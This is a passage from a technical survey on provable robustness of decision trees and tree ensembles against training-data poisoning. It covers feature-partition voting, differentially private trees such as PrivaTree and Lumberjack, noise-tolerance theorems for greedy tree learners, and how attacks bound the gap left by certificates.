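| Ames | 5 groups | about 70 | 84.6% | 72.0% | 39.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ames | 11 groups | 32 | 78.5% | 71.0% | 58.7% | 41.0% | 22.5% | 0% |
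| Ames | 21 groups | about 17 | 65.5% | 60.4% | 54.9% | 50.2% | 41.6% | 22.9% |
| Ames | 31 groups | about 11 | 57.7% | 54.9% | 51.5% | 48.1% | 42.7% | 32.1% |
| Ames | Randomised ablation | – | – | 59.7% | 49.5% | 41.3% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| Ames | Constant | – | 31.4% | 31.4% | 31.4% | 31.4% | 31.4% | 31.4% |

Hammoudeh and Lowd summarise these results by the median certified budget, the largest number of altered columns for which at least half the test predictions are accurate and certified. With 21 groups, this median is four columns on Weather and three on Ames, compared with one on each for randomised ablation. On both datasets, only just over half the predictions meet the criterion at the median budget. On Ames, 147 of the 293 test houses are certified for three columns, and one fewer would have lowered the median to two.

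The protection reduces accuracy by about 17 points on Weather and 23 on Ames, compared with one model trained on all the columns. Using five groups reduces it by only about seven points on Weather and three on Ames, and is the best choice in the table against a single bad column.

Randomised ablation had to use linear models because ordinary tree learners cannot train on data with randomly hidden columns, so part of feature partitioning's improvement could come from the trees. With linear submodels and 15 groups, feature partitioning still certified a median of three columns on Weather and two on Ames, at about the same accuracy as randomised ablation. Boosted trees added one more column on each dataset. Feature partitioning takes about 0.1 milliseconds to certify a Weather prediction, compared with 0.3 seconds for randomised ablation. Training 31 Weather submodels took under five minutes.

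A budget of a few columns can cover millions of altered values. With 45 groups, 35.1% of Weather predictions are certified for seven columns, which allows about 21 million altered values in the training data. But certificates for large budgets are of little use if a constant prediction does as well. On Ames, the best LightGBM ensemble is only 0.3 points ahead of the constant at eight columns and ties with it at ten. On Weather, its lead shrinks to one point at ten columns.

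### Columns that fail together

Correlated columns can help this method. If columns in different groups carry similar information, the submodels trained on those groups can each predict well without the others. But correlated columns often have a common source, so one fault or one attacker may alter them all.

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Weather data, whose 123 meteorological features are derived from station measurements and forecast models, so a single forecast model may supply many columns. Suppose one supplier provides 20 of the 128 columns and a user assigns the columns at random to 21 groups. The supplier's columns will be in about 14 groups on average, but a prediction can withstand losing at most ten votes, so no certificate covers this supplier.

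An attacker may also have to change related columns together to keep the records plausible. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, describes an attack called FENCE that groups correlated features into families and, when it changes one feature, adjusts those that depend on it. Similarly, if a program turns "neighbourhood" into a separate yes-or-no column for each neighbourhood, falsifying neighbourhoods throughout the table can alter all of those columns. The number of columns depends on such encoding choices, and Ames had 253 in the earlier XGBoost experiments.

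The remedy is to keep all the columns from one source in the same group. The proof counts altered groups, so altering any number of columns in one group affects only one vote. A user who groups columns by supplier can therefore treat the proven limit as a number of dishonest suppliers. But the groups may be very unequal, and a group with most of the useful columns still has only one vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test such a grouping.

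### When one column carries most of the signal

If one column contains nearly all the useful information, only one submodel can predict well, and the others outvote it however the features are grouped. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, point out that this limit applies to every learning algorithm, since an accurate model needs more than b useful features if an attacker can alter any b features at will.

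Their method is an earlier forest designed for attacks on the input alone. To withstand b altered features, it divides the features into 2b + 1 groups and trains one tree on each, so most of the trees use no altered feature. It repeats this with new random groups and combines all the trees. On Spambase, altering two features of each email cut an ordinary random forest's accuracy from 96% to 18%. The partitioned forest's accuracy, with b set to 4, fell from 88% to 77%. Its guarantee does not cover changes to the training data, partly because the program discards any set of trees that does no better than always predicting the more common label. An attacker who altered a training column could change which sets pass that test.

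With 127 groups on Weather, nearly every submodel has only one column, which is too little information to predict well. Accuracy falls to 23.4%, barely above the 21.9% from always predicting a constant. A submodel with an uninformative column tends to predict a typical temperature for every input. On an unusually cold day, all such predictions are too high, so they push the median up instead of cancelling out. Ordinary inputs are therefore probably much easier to certify than extreme ones.

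### Altered labels

Every submodel trains on all the labels, so in the worst case one flipped label changes every vote. The certificate therefore covers no label flips, however many feature columns it covers.

Hammoudeh and Lowd propose two extensions that also cover flipped labels. In the first, each submodel is trained on its own share of the records as well as its own columns. In the second, each submodel is trained on its own columns for all the records, but with labels only for its own share and the rest as unlabelled data. In both, one flipped label should affect only one submodel, so the same budget covers altered columns and flipped labels combined. For example, a prediction with a budget of six would tolerate four altered columns and two flipped labels.

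As written, however, the rule that assigns records to submodels may depend on the records' features and labels, which the attacker can change. Altering one column could then reassign every record and change all the submodels, and flipping a label could move a record to another submodel. Assigning records by row number fixes this, since this attacker cannot add, remove or reorder rows.

Neither extension has been tested, and the first would leave each submodel with very little data. On Ames with 21 groups, each submodel would have to predict house prices from about 126 sales and 17 columns.

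## Differentially private trees

Training an ensemble's submodels on separate records or columns limits how many of them an attacker can reach. Another approach is to add random noise during training so that no single record can have much effect on the model. Differential privacy does this to protect the people in a dataset, because a model that hardly depends on any one person's record reveals little about that person. The same limit on each record's influence also makes the model hard to poison.

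A learner L is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets T and T′ that differ by the addition or removal of one record, and for any set S of possible models,

Pr[L(T) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[L(T′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come from the noise in training. The condition works in both directions, so one record can multiply or divide the chance of any outcome by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.105. The number ε is called the privacy budget and is separate from the poisoning budget. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

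Antidote can verify an ordinary deterministic learner, but such a learner cannot be differentially private unless it ignores its data. If one record changes the learned tree, the probability of the old tree drops from 1 to 0, which violates the e^ε bound for any finite ε.

### From one record to many

Suppose an attacker makes k changes to the clean training set, each adding or removing one record. Each change alters any probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so all k together alter it by a factor of at most e^(kε). As in partition voting, modifying a record counts as two changes.

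Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this to limit what an attacker can achieve. For accuracy, the argument is short. The expected accuracy on a test set is the average, over the test inputs, of the chance that training produces a model with the right answer. Each chance keeps at least a share e^(−kε) of its clean value, so the average does too:

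expected accuracy after poisoning ≥ e^(−kε) · expected accuracy on clean data.

With ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the factor is e^(−1), so the guaranteed accuracy is 37% of the clean accuracy. A tree with 90% clean accuracy is guaranteed only 33%, which is worse than guessing between two equally common labels.

By the same reasoning, the chance of a wrong answer can grow by a factor of at most e^(kε), so ten changes can raise an expected error of 10% to at most 27%. This guarantees an expected accuracy of at least 73%, much better than the 33% from the bound on accuracy. (The bound on errors corresponds to the half of Ma and colleagues' theorem that deals with negative costs.) The bound on errors is stronger while accuracy is well above 50%, and the bound on accuracy is stronger below that. Both hold for each change, so we can apply whichever is better at each step.

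| Changes (ε = 0.1) | Share of clean accuracy kept | Floor from accuracy alone | Floor from both bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 81.4% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 60.7% | 54.6% | 83.5% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 33.1% | 72.8% |
| 20 | 13.5% | 12.2% | 33.8% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 0.004% | 0.01% |

The last two columns assume a clean accuracy of 90%. Even the better floor guarantees almost nothing after 50 changes, whether the training set has a thousand records or a million.

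### Keeping the most probable label

Privacy also gives a guarantee for a single input. Let p₁ be the probability that training produces a model that gives the input its most probable label, and p₂ the probability for the runner-up. After k changes, the first is still at least e^(−kε)p₁ and the second is at most e^(kε)p₂. The order therefore cannot change if

p₁ > e^(2kε) · p₂.

For ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the leading label must be more than 7.4 times as probable as the runner-up. With two labels, its probability must be above 88%.

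*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a more general condition, which uses a learner's full range of privacy guarantees instead of a single ε. For a learner about which we know only ε, it adds a second way to pass:

p₁ − p₂ > 1 − e^(−kε).

In the example, the gap must exceed 63 percentage points, so with two labels a probability of 82% is enough. The paper tests its method on image classifiers, not on trees.

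To use either condition, a defender must estimate p₁ and p₂ by training many trees with fresh noise and counting the labels they predict, as in bagging. The certificate then applies to the trees' vote. Each tree released would weaken the privacy guarantee, but this doesn't matter to a defender who only wants protection from poisoning.

### How PrivaTree grows a tree

PrivaTree, a 2023 algorithm, trains a single private tree that comes with a poisoning bound. It follows the usual greedy procedure but replaces each choice that depends on the data with a noisy one.

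PrivaTree first fixes the possible thresholds by dividing each numerical feature's publicly known range into ten bins of equal width. An age range of 0 to 120, for example, gives bins of 12 years. Because the thresholds do not depend on the training data, this step uses none of the privacy budget. If most values fall in one or two bins, however, few of the thresholds are useful. For categorical features, it puts the categories in a fixed order and splits that sequence in two.

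At each node, it computes the Gini impurity of every candidate split and chooses one with a method called permute-and-flip. This goes through the candidates in random order and accepts each with probability

exp(−ε′ · g / (2Δ)),

where ε′ is the privacy budget for the choice, g is how much worse the candidate's score is than the best one, and Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one record can change a score. The best candidate is always accepted if its turn comes, but a worse one may be accepted first.

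One record can change the impurity by up to 0.5 in a tiny group, but by much less in a large one. PrivaTree therefore spends half of the node's privacy budget on a noisy count of its records, m, and sets

Δ = 1 − (m/(m + 1))² − (1/(m + 1))² = 2m/(m + 1)².

For a count of 100 this is about 0.02, so the choice needs 25 times less noise than with a sensitivity of 0.5.

Permute-and-flip also chooses the leaf labels, with the number of records of each label as the score and a sensitivity of 1. In a leaf with 60 white and 40 black records and a privacy budget of 0.05, black is 20 records behind, so its acceptance probability is e^(−0.5), or 61%. Black comes first in the random order half the time, so the leaf gets the wrong label with a probability of 30%. With 600 white and 400 black records, this probability falls to 0.3%.

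### Dividing the privacy budget

Any one record passes through one node at each level of the tree and ends in one leaf. Nodes on the same level hold different records, so they can each use the same allowance without adding to the total. For a tree of depth d, the total is

ε = d · ε_node + ε_leaf.

PrivaTree gives the leaves just enough of the privacy budget ε to keep the extra error from noisy labels below a limit, which its designers set at 1%, but never more than half of ε. With two labels, N training records and a tree of depth d, their formula for the amount needed simplifies to 2^d / (e · 0.01 · N), which is about 589/N at depth 4. The nodes get the rest, divided equally among the levels.

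With ε = 0.1 and 10,000 records, the leaves would need 0.059 of the privacy budget, so they get the maximum of 0.05 and each level gets 0.0125. Half of each level's share goes to the noisy count, which leaves 0.00625 for choosing the split. At the first node, a split whose impurity is 0.05 higher than the best split's still has an acceptance probability of about 46%, so the choice is close to random. With 100,000 records, the leaves need only 0.006, so the levels get more, and the same split has an acceptance probability of less than one in a million.

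### Accuracy compared with earlier private trees

The PrivaTree paper compares its method with three earlier ones on 29 classification tasks, using trees of depth 4. DiffPrivLib, IBM's privacy library, chooses splits at random and uses the whole privacy budget to label the leaves. BDPT chooses splits from the data but leaks some information about numerical values, and DPGDF works only with categorical features. The table gives accuracy at ε = 0.1 for a selection of tasks.

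| Dataset | Records | Ordinary tree | PrivaTree | DiffPrivLib | BDPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype (numerical) | 566,602 | 74.0% | 72.8% | 53.1% | 50.1% |
| MiniBooNE | 72,998 | 87.1% | 76.3% | 50.3% | 50.0% |
| Adult | 45,222 | 84.0% | 78.2% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| Credit | 16,714 | 74.8% | 52.3% | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| MagicTelescope | 13,376 | 78.1% | 65.8% | 66.3% | 50.0% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 75.3% | 99.8% |
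| Breast cancer | 683 | 95.0% | 88.7% | 92.1% | 66.9% |
| Average of all tasks | | 76.2% | 64.9% | 60.0% | 57.2% |

PrivaTree beats DiffPrivLib on 18 of the 29 tasks, although many differences are small. Its biggest advantages tend to be on large datasets. On small datasets, random splits with well-labelled leaves can do better, because there is not enough privacy budget to find good splits.

The equal-width bins also lower accuracy. A version whose bins each hold about the same number of training records averages 68.9%, but it is not private because it places the bins without adding noise. Private versions of these bins used too much of the privacy budget to be worthwhile.

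### How much poisoning the bound covers

For poisoning, the PrivaTree paper uses the bound on accuracy from Ma and colleagues. It reports the resulting lower bounds on accuracy when different percentages of the training set are poisoned. The two labels are equally common in all the datasets below.

| Dataset | ε | Clean accuracy | Floor at 0.1% poisoned | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioresponse | 0.01 | 49.5% | 48.6% | 43.5% | 37.8% |
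| Bioresponse | 0.1 | 51.5% | 42.1% | 14.0% | 3.5% |
| MagicTelescope | 0.01 | 58.5% | 52.9% | 34.4% | 20.1% |
| MagicTelescope | 0.1 | 65.4% | 24.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Electricity | 0.01 | 56.3% | 41.7% | 12.2% | 2.6% |
| Electricity | 0.1 | 61.1% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Higgs | 0.01 | 53.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Higgs | 0.1 | 59.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A program that always gave the same label would be right half the time, whatever the attacker did. Only one guaranteed accuracy in the table is higher than that, for MagicTelescope with about ten poisoned records and ε = 0.01. Private logistic regression usually had slightly lower guarantees than PrivaTree. Partition voting over 1,000 trees had much stronger ones, but the voting ensemble is neither private nor easy to read.

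The Higgs floors are so low because the bound depends on the number of changed records, not the percentage, and 0.1% of that training set is about 750 records. But a large dataset also allows a smaller ε. On Covertype, with about 453,000 training records, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers accuracy only from 72.8% to 72.4%. At ε = 0.01, the bound on errors guarantees an expected accuracy of at least 69% after ten changes and 54% after 50.

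The bound on errors would help most where the tree is nearly always right. On Nursery with ε = 0.1, PrivaTree's accuracy rounds to 100.0%. If its true expected accuracy is at least 99.95%, the bound on errors guarantees at least 99.8% after ten changes, whereas the bound on accuracy guarantees only 37%. However, PrivaTree's accuracy was measured over only five training runs. A 1% chance of producing a bad tree would probably not show up in so few runs, and it could lower the guaranteed accuracy considerably.

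### A backdoor in handwritten digits

PrivaTree was also tested against an actual attack, using about 11,200 training images of handwritten zeros and ones. The attacker copies some zeros, adds a small pattern in the bottom right corner, labels the copies as ones and adds them to the training set. The attack succeeds on a test image of a zero if the tree classifies it as a one once the pattern is added.

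Poisoning 0.01% of the training set, about one image, gave a success rate of nearly 100% against an ordinary tree. Against PrivaTree, the average success rate stayed below 20% even with 1% of the training set poisoned. Some of those successes may be ordinary mistakes, since noise makes the tree less accurate. Without poisoning, accuracy was 99.6% for the ordinary tree, 95.1% for PrivaTree with ε = 0.1 and 77.7% with ε = 0.01.

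The proven limit on the success rate is

1 − e^(−kε) · (1 − s),

where s is the success rate without poisoning. For 112 poisoned images, this is at least 67% with ε = 0.01 and practically 100% with ε = 0.1. So the tree with ε = 0.1 resisted this attack well, but almost none of that resistance is proven. Ma and colleagues found a similar gap when they designed attacks against private linear models. A better attack might close part of it, or the bound may be too pessimistic for these learners.

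### A guarantee about training

These guarantees apply to the distribution of trees that training could produce rather than to any particular tree. If an input gets the right label in 95% of training runs, one tree in 20 gets it wrong, and the proof doesn't show whether the deployed tree is one of them. But Antidote's proofs and partition voting apply to the specific model that was trained.

Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training data and the algorithm but not the random noise. The bounds require the test inputs to be chosen independently of the noise, so they do not cover an attacker who, after seeing a released tree, searches it for leaves with wrong labels and picks inputs that end up there. This search is easy with a single tree because anyone can read its rules.

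If the operator retrains with fresh noise, the bound holds for the new tree even if the attacker chose the poison after studying the old one. If the operator reuses the same random seed, the guarantee no longer holds, because the attacker may work out the noise and test different poisons in advance. Frequent retraining also gives the attacker more chances. An attack that works in 5% of runs has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 runs.

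### When the privacy proof has a gap

The poisoning bound depends entirely on the privacy proof, and such proofs for trees are often wrong. In *Lumberjack*, Lebeda, Erb and colleagues (2026) report privacy problems in more than ten papers on private trees and forests, including every method they examined that chooses splits greedily.

PrivaTree has been criticised for never splitting a node whose records all share a label. A single record with a different label can make the tree split that node, so an outcome that had zero probability becomes possible. This violates ε-differential privacy, because zero multiplied by e^ε is still zero. A later version of PrivaTree avoids the problem by stopping only at the depth limit.

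That version still appears to have another gap, because it calculates the sensitivity from the noisy count. In the example with 10,000 records, each count has a privacy budget of 0.00625, so a node with five records gets a noisy count of 100 or more over a quarter of the time. At a count of 100, PrivaTree calculates that one record can change the impurity by 0.02, but with five records the change can be 0.28. Choosing the split could then use up to 0.089 of the privacy budget instead of 0.00625. Lebeda and colleagues object to a similar calculation in an earlier private forest. Using the fixed sensitivity of 0.5 would be safe but would make the splits much noisier. The measured accuracies and attack results are valid either way, but the floors above hold only if the learner is ε-private.

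### Private forests since then

Lebeda and colleagues' own method, Lumberjack, grows a forest with random splits and uses part of the privacy budget for noisy tests of whether a node has enough records to keep splitting. Testing every node on a path of 100 would require a lot of noise. Because a node never has more records than the nodes above it, Lumberjack can use binary search instead. It tests the middle node first, then searches the lower half of the path if that node has enough records and the upper half if it does not. A record then affects at most seven tests per tree instead of 100. In experiments on five datasets, Lumberjack was more accurate than four earlier private forest methods.

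Lumberjack has no poisoning bound of its own, but Ma and colleagues' results apply to it. Lumberjack satisfies a weaker form of privacy, which adds a small constant δ to the right side of the definition. When δ is positive, the guaranteed accuracy falls to zero after enough changes to the training data, whereas it stays above zero when δ = 0. Lumberjack's experiments use δ = 10⁻⁶ and values of ε from 0.5 to 8. Even at ε = 0.5, a forest with 80% accuracy is guaranteed only about 10% after five changes and, by Ma and colleagues' formula, zero after 27.

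As of December 2026, no newer private forest or boosting method seems to have a useful poisoning bound. Work that treats privacy and poisoning together, such as *Abstract Gradient Training*, has focused on models trained by gradient descent. When privacy is not also required, partition voting usually gives tree ensembles a stronger guarantee against poisoning.

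## A theorem on noise tolerance for standard tree algorithms

Partition voting and differential privacy protect only learners built to use them. Antidote can verify an ordinary tree, but each proof covers one input and usually a small number of poisoned records. In *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) proved that if an attacker replaces a small enough share of the training records, the ordinary greedy learner still produces a tree with low average error, whichever records the attacker picks. The guarantee rests on an assumption about the data, and it doesn't show which predictions are safe.

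### The attack and the assumption

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced the threat model that the theorem uses. The model starts with a clean sample of n records from a distribution D. An adversary sees the whole sample and replaces up to ηn of the records with any features and labels it chooses, where η is called the noise rate. The learner trains a tree on the result, and the tree's error is the chance that it mislabels a fresh, clean record from D.

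Some error is unavoidable under this attack. For nearly any learning problem, 2η is the lowest error that a learner can guarantee if it outputs a fixed classifier, as Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*

The theorem assumes that the learner can always find a slightly useful test. A test's usefulness is measured by its gap, which is the share of positive records that pass it minus the share of negative records that pass it. On the 13 points, the test x > 10 passes four of the six black records and none of the seven white ones, so its gap is 2/3. In every region that the tests can carve out and that contains both labels, some test must have a gap of at least γ in either direction. If the 13 points were the whole population, γ would be 1/3, because no test has a larger gap in the hardest region, x ≤ 11, which contains seven white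 and three black records.

The number γ is called the advantage, because a test with a gap of γ labels a balanced group correctly (1 + γ)/2 of the time, compared with 1/2 for guessing. (The paper gives 1/2 + γ, but its own definition yields half that advantage.)

Under this assumption, Blanc and colleagues prove that the learner reaches an error of at most ε if the noise rate is at most a constant times εγ and the tree has at least exp(O(1/(γ²ε²))) leaves. The guarantee requires a large training sample and holds with high probability over the draw of the clean sample. Unlike Antidote's learner, which grows a tree to a fixed depth, this one repeatedly splits whichever leaf would lower the tree's total impurity the most, until it reaches a set number of leaves.

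### Why impurity keeps falling

The proof treats the tree as a form of boosting, in the general sense of combining many weak rules into an accurate one. The weak rules are the tests at the nodes. Kearns and Mansour introduced this view in 1996 for clean data.

Blanc and colleagues double the usual Gini impurity to G(p) = 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of positive labels, so that it equals 1 when the labels are evenly split. A tree's impurity is the average of G over its leaves, weighted by the share of records in each. It starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so if every split lowers it by a guaranteed amount, splitting must end.

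Suppose that a test sends a share τ of a group one way and that the shares of positive labels on the two sides differ by δ. The split lowers the group's impurity by 4τ(1 − τ)δ². The covariance between the test and the label is τ(1 − τ)δ, and τ(1 − τ) is never more than 1/4, so

gain ≥ 16 · Cov(h, y)².

For the split x ≤ 10 on the 13 points, the absolute value of the covariance is 0.166. This guarantees a gain of at least 0.44, and the actual gain is 0.52.

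On clean data, the assumption gives every leaf a test whose covariance with the label is at least γp(1 − p). Noise can hide part of this. If it changes a share η_ℓ of the data in leaf ℓ, it shifts p(1 − p) by at most η_ℓ and the covariance by at most 2η_ℓ. The same test therefore still has a measured covariance of at least

γp(1 − p) − 3η_ℓ,

where p is now the share of positive labels in the corrupted data.

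An attacker can concentrate the noise in a few leaves, but the average of η_ℓ, weighted by leaf size, is at most 2η. Let e be the tree's error on the corrupted data. The average of p(1 − p) is at least e/2, and the average measured covariance is therefore at least γe/2 − 6η. When e is at least ε + 12η/γ, this covariance bound is at least γε/2, so the average gain is at least 16(γε/2)² = 4γ²ε².

If the tree has s leaves, at least one of them must contribute 4γ²ε²/s or more to that average, and the learner picks the leaf that contributes the most. Growing the tree from one leaf to t therefore lowers its impurity by at least

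4γ²ε²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(t − 1)) ≥ 4γ²ε² ln t.

The total cannot exceed 1, so e must drop below ε + 12η/γ by the time the tree has about exp(1/(4γ²ε²)) leaves. The error on clean data is at most η higher, which gives

error < ε + 12η/γ + η.

This argument covers an attacker who corrupts the distribution before the sample is drawn, whereas a nasty attacker sees the sample before corrupting it. To cover the nasty attacker, the proof relies on *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021). The paper shows that seeing the sample gives an attacker almost no advantage against a learner that uses its data only to estimate averages, if the sample is large enough. Tree learners meet this condition because they use only counts. By contrast, an attacker who sees the sample and can change a few records can easily control a program that checks whether the number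 of positive records is divisible by 100. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) later extended the result to other learners, provided they train on a random part of a much larger sample.

### Which impurity functions qualify

Only the inequality for the gain depends on the choice of impurity. If an impurity function's second derivative is at most −κ everywhere, for some positive κ, the inequality holds with 2κ in place of 16. Gini impurity has κ = 8. Entropy, which the algorithms ID3 and C4.5 use, has κ ≈ 5.8, so its guaranteed gain is about 72% of Gini's.

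Misclassification impurity, the share of records outside the majority, does not qualify, because its graph consists of two straight lines. If a group has 80 white and 20 black records, and a split puts 50 white records on one side and the rest on the other, 20 records are outside the majority both before and after the split. The measured gain is therefore zero, even though one side is now pure. Blanc and colleagues state their main result for "all impurity functions", but the proof needs the condition on the second derivative.

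### What the bound gives in numbers

The table uses the constants from the proof, for Gini impurity.

| Advantage γ | ε | Noise rate η | Guaranteed error | Leaves needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.1% | 12.5% | 10⁴³ |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.4% | 20.0% | 10⁴³ |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 35.0% | 10⁴³ |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.1% | 16.1% | 10²⁷¹ |
| 0.2 | 10% | 1% | 71.0% | 10²⁷¹ |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.1% | 32.5% | 67,000 |

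No real tree has 10⁴³ leaves. Even the 67,000 leaves in the last row would need too much data, because the proof requires a sample size that grows with the fourth power of the number of leaves, and 67,000⁴ is about 2 × 10¹⁹. On the 13 points, a single bad record is a noise rate of 7.7%, and the guaranteed bound on the error is well above 100%.

The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the quantities depend on each other than for its specific numbers. The number of leaves does not depend on the number of features, and the tolerable noise grows in proportion to the advantage. Better constants would help, but even without noise, some problems require a number of leaves exponential in 1/γ².

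### Why the advantage limits the noise

When the advantage γ is small, even the best test in a leaf may have a small covariance with the label, which a little noise can hide. In a leaf where 10% of the labels belong to the minority class, p(1 − p) is 0.09. With γ = 0.2, the best test may have a covariance of only 0.018 with the label, and noise of 0.6% within the leaf is enough to cancel the guarantee. The covariance is also smaller in purer leaves, so a lower target error ε allows less noise.

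Blanc and colleagues show that this limit is close to the best possible. In their counterexample, each record has d features, coded as −1 or 1, and the label depends on only k of them. Each relevant feature has the same small covariance with the label. The attacker adds fake records in which all k relevant features point to the wrong label. If the covariance is 0.02, making about 2% of the data fake is enough to cancel it for all k features.

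Every test then has zero gain, so gain does not distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones. If the learner breaks ties badly, it splits on irrelevant features and needs about 2^(d − k) leaves before its error falls below the target. This attack works at noise rates of about εγ · log(1/ε), only a constant and a logarithmic factor above the proven safe rate.

### When labels flip at random

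Trees tolerate far more noise when no attacker chooses where it goes. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2016) studies symmetric label noise with two labels, where each label flips with probability η regardless of the record's features or true label.

In a large group, a share p of positive labels becomes p(1 − 2η) + η. The Gini gain of every split then shrinks by the same factor:

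noisy gain = (1 − 2η)² · clean gain.

If 40% of labels flip, every gain falls to 4% of its original value, so the best split does not change. The majority label in each leaf also stays the same as long as η is below one half. With enough data, the learner therefore builds the same tree as it would from clean labels. An attacker who can choose which records to mislabel can do damage at much lower rates, because the flips need not be spread evenly across the leaves.

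The two theorems cover different impurity functions. Random flips don't change how misclassification impurity ranks splits, but the theorem on nasty noise excludes this function. That theorem covers entropy, but Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which 40% random flips change which of two splits entropy ranks higher. Their theorem requires the best split to stay the same, while Blanc and colleagues only need some split to make progress.

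How much data is enough depends on the majority in each leaf. If the two labels' shares differ by ρ, the majority survives with a probability of at least 1 − q when the leaf has

2 ln(1/q) / (ρ²(1 − 2η)²)

records. For an 80–20 majority and a 5% chance of failure, this is 47 records when 20% of labels flip and 417 when 40% do. Wilton and Ye (2024), in *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels*, prove a similar bound for more than two labels. They also find that misclassification impurity tends to stop splitting early, which helps when many labels are wrong but can make the tree too simple when few are.

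Ghosh and colleagues tested scikit-learn's trees, with at least 50 records per leaf, and forests of 100 trees. The table shows accuracy on clean test data.

| Dataset | Records (about) | Tree: clean | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | Forest: clean | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 19,000 | 84.1% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 85.8% | 85.6% | 82.7% |
| Spam | 4,600 | 89.0% | 87.4% | 79.6% | 91.8% | 91.5% | 88.7% |
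| Splice | 3,200 | 91.4% | 89.8% | 73.6% | 94.6% | 93.0% | 81.9% |
| Breast cancer | 700 | 92.4% | 90.5% | 83.7% | 96.1% | 96.3% | 91.9% |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowers the trees' accuracy by less than two points on all four datasets. Flipping 40% lowers it by six to 18 points, probably because the leaves are too small for that much noise.

### Low average error with fragile predictions

The theorem of Blanc and colleagues is consistent with the instability of trees, where deleting one record can change a prediction. A tree can keep a low average error under every attack even if each of its predictions is fragile.

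Suppose a tree has 10,000 training records in 125 leaves of 80 records each, and every leaf has a 60–20 majority. Flipping 21 majority labels in a leaf turns 60–20 into 39–41 and reverses its prediction. An attacker with a budget of 50 flips can do this to any two leaves. If the splits stay the same and the training data are representative, those two leaves receive 1.6% of inputs, and their error rises from 25% to 75%. The tree's average error therefore rises only from 25% to 25.8%.

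However, the attacker can choose any two leaves, so no prediction is pointwise robust at this budget. A pointwise verifier would therefore certify 0% of inputs, even though a bound on average error would correctly show almost no loss. That bound gives little assurance to an applicant whose loan depends on one prediction, because an attacker who wants to change that decision can use the whole budget on the leaf that determines it.

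*Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015) shows a similar effect with random noise. In its two-dimensional example, the label at every point is random but more likely to be positive than negative. A forest of 500 trees fits every negative training point, yet it labels 94% of the area positive. Each negative point changes the predictions only for inputs close to it.

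A user also cannot check the theorem's assumption on a given dataset, because it concerns the clean population in every region that the tests can define, and the user has only a finite sample that may already be poisoned. Blanc and colleagues prove the assumption in one special case, where the features are binary and independent and a monotone tree with s leaves gives the true labels. (Monotone means that raising a feature never changes the label from positive to negative.) The advantage is then at least 1/log₂ s, or 1/4 for a tree with 16 leaves. Features in real tables, such as income and education, are rarely independent.

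Trees can also work when the assumption fails. One of Ghosh and colleagues' test problems is a two-by-two checkerboard, where no threshold on a single feature separates the classes at all, so γ is zero. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee, but their tree was 99.95% accurate on clean data and 98.97% accurate with 40% of the labels flipped. The learner picks its first split based on chance differences in the sample, and useful splits usually appear after that.

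### Forests and boosting

In 2022, Blanc and colleagues named random forests and XGBoost as the natural next step. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable theorem for either under nasty noise. Ghosh and colleagues extend their own result to forests, but only for random label flips and large samples.

A bound for single trees implies a crude bound for bagged trees. If the trees' average error is e, their majority vote is wrong on at most a fraction 2e of inputs, because at least half the trees must be wrong whenever the vote is wrong. The forest's guarantee is therefore worse than a single tree's, although forests are usually more accurate. The bound also doesn't cover forests that consider only a random subset of features at each split, since the subset may leave out the useful test that is assumed to exist.

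The known results for boosting concern specially designed algorithms. *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* (2024) notes that the classic boosting algorithm AdaBoost has long been known to perform poorly with noisy data. Smooth boosting addresses this by limiting how much weight the algorithm can put on any one record. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* proves that if the weak learner tolerates malicious noise at a rate of η, smooth boosting can reach an error of ε under nasty noise at a rate proportional to ηε. Malicious noise is a milder attack in which chance decides which records the adversary may replace. The proof does not cover XGBoost or LightGBM.

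## Attacks on trees and the gap they leave

Every guarantee so far limits the attacker from one side. A proof that n changes to the training data cannot alter a prediction shows that an attacker needs at least n + 1, but the true number may be much higher. Attacks supply the other limit. If someone finds a training set with m changes that does alter the prediction, then m changes are enough. So if r is the smallest number of changes that works,

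n + 1 ≤ r ≤ m.

If a proof shows that a prediction withstands up to n changes to the training data, and an attack alters the prediction with m changes, it is unknown whether budgets from n + 1 to m − 1 are enough to alter it. A failed attack does not narrow this range, because a better one might succeed. The range is valid only if the proof and the attack concern the same learner, data and kind of change.

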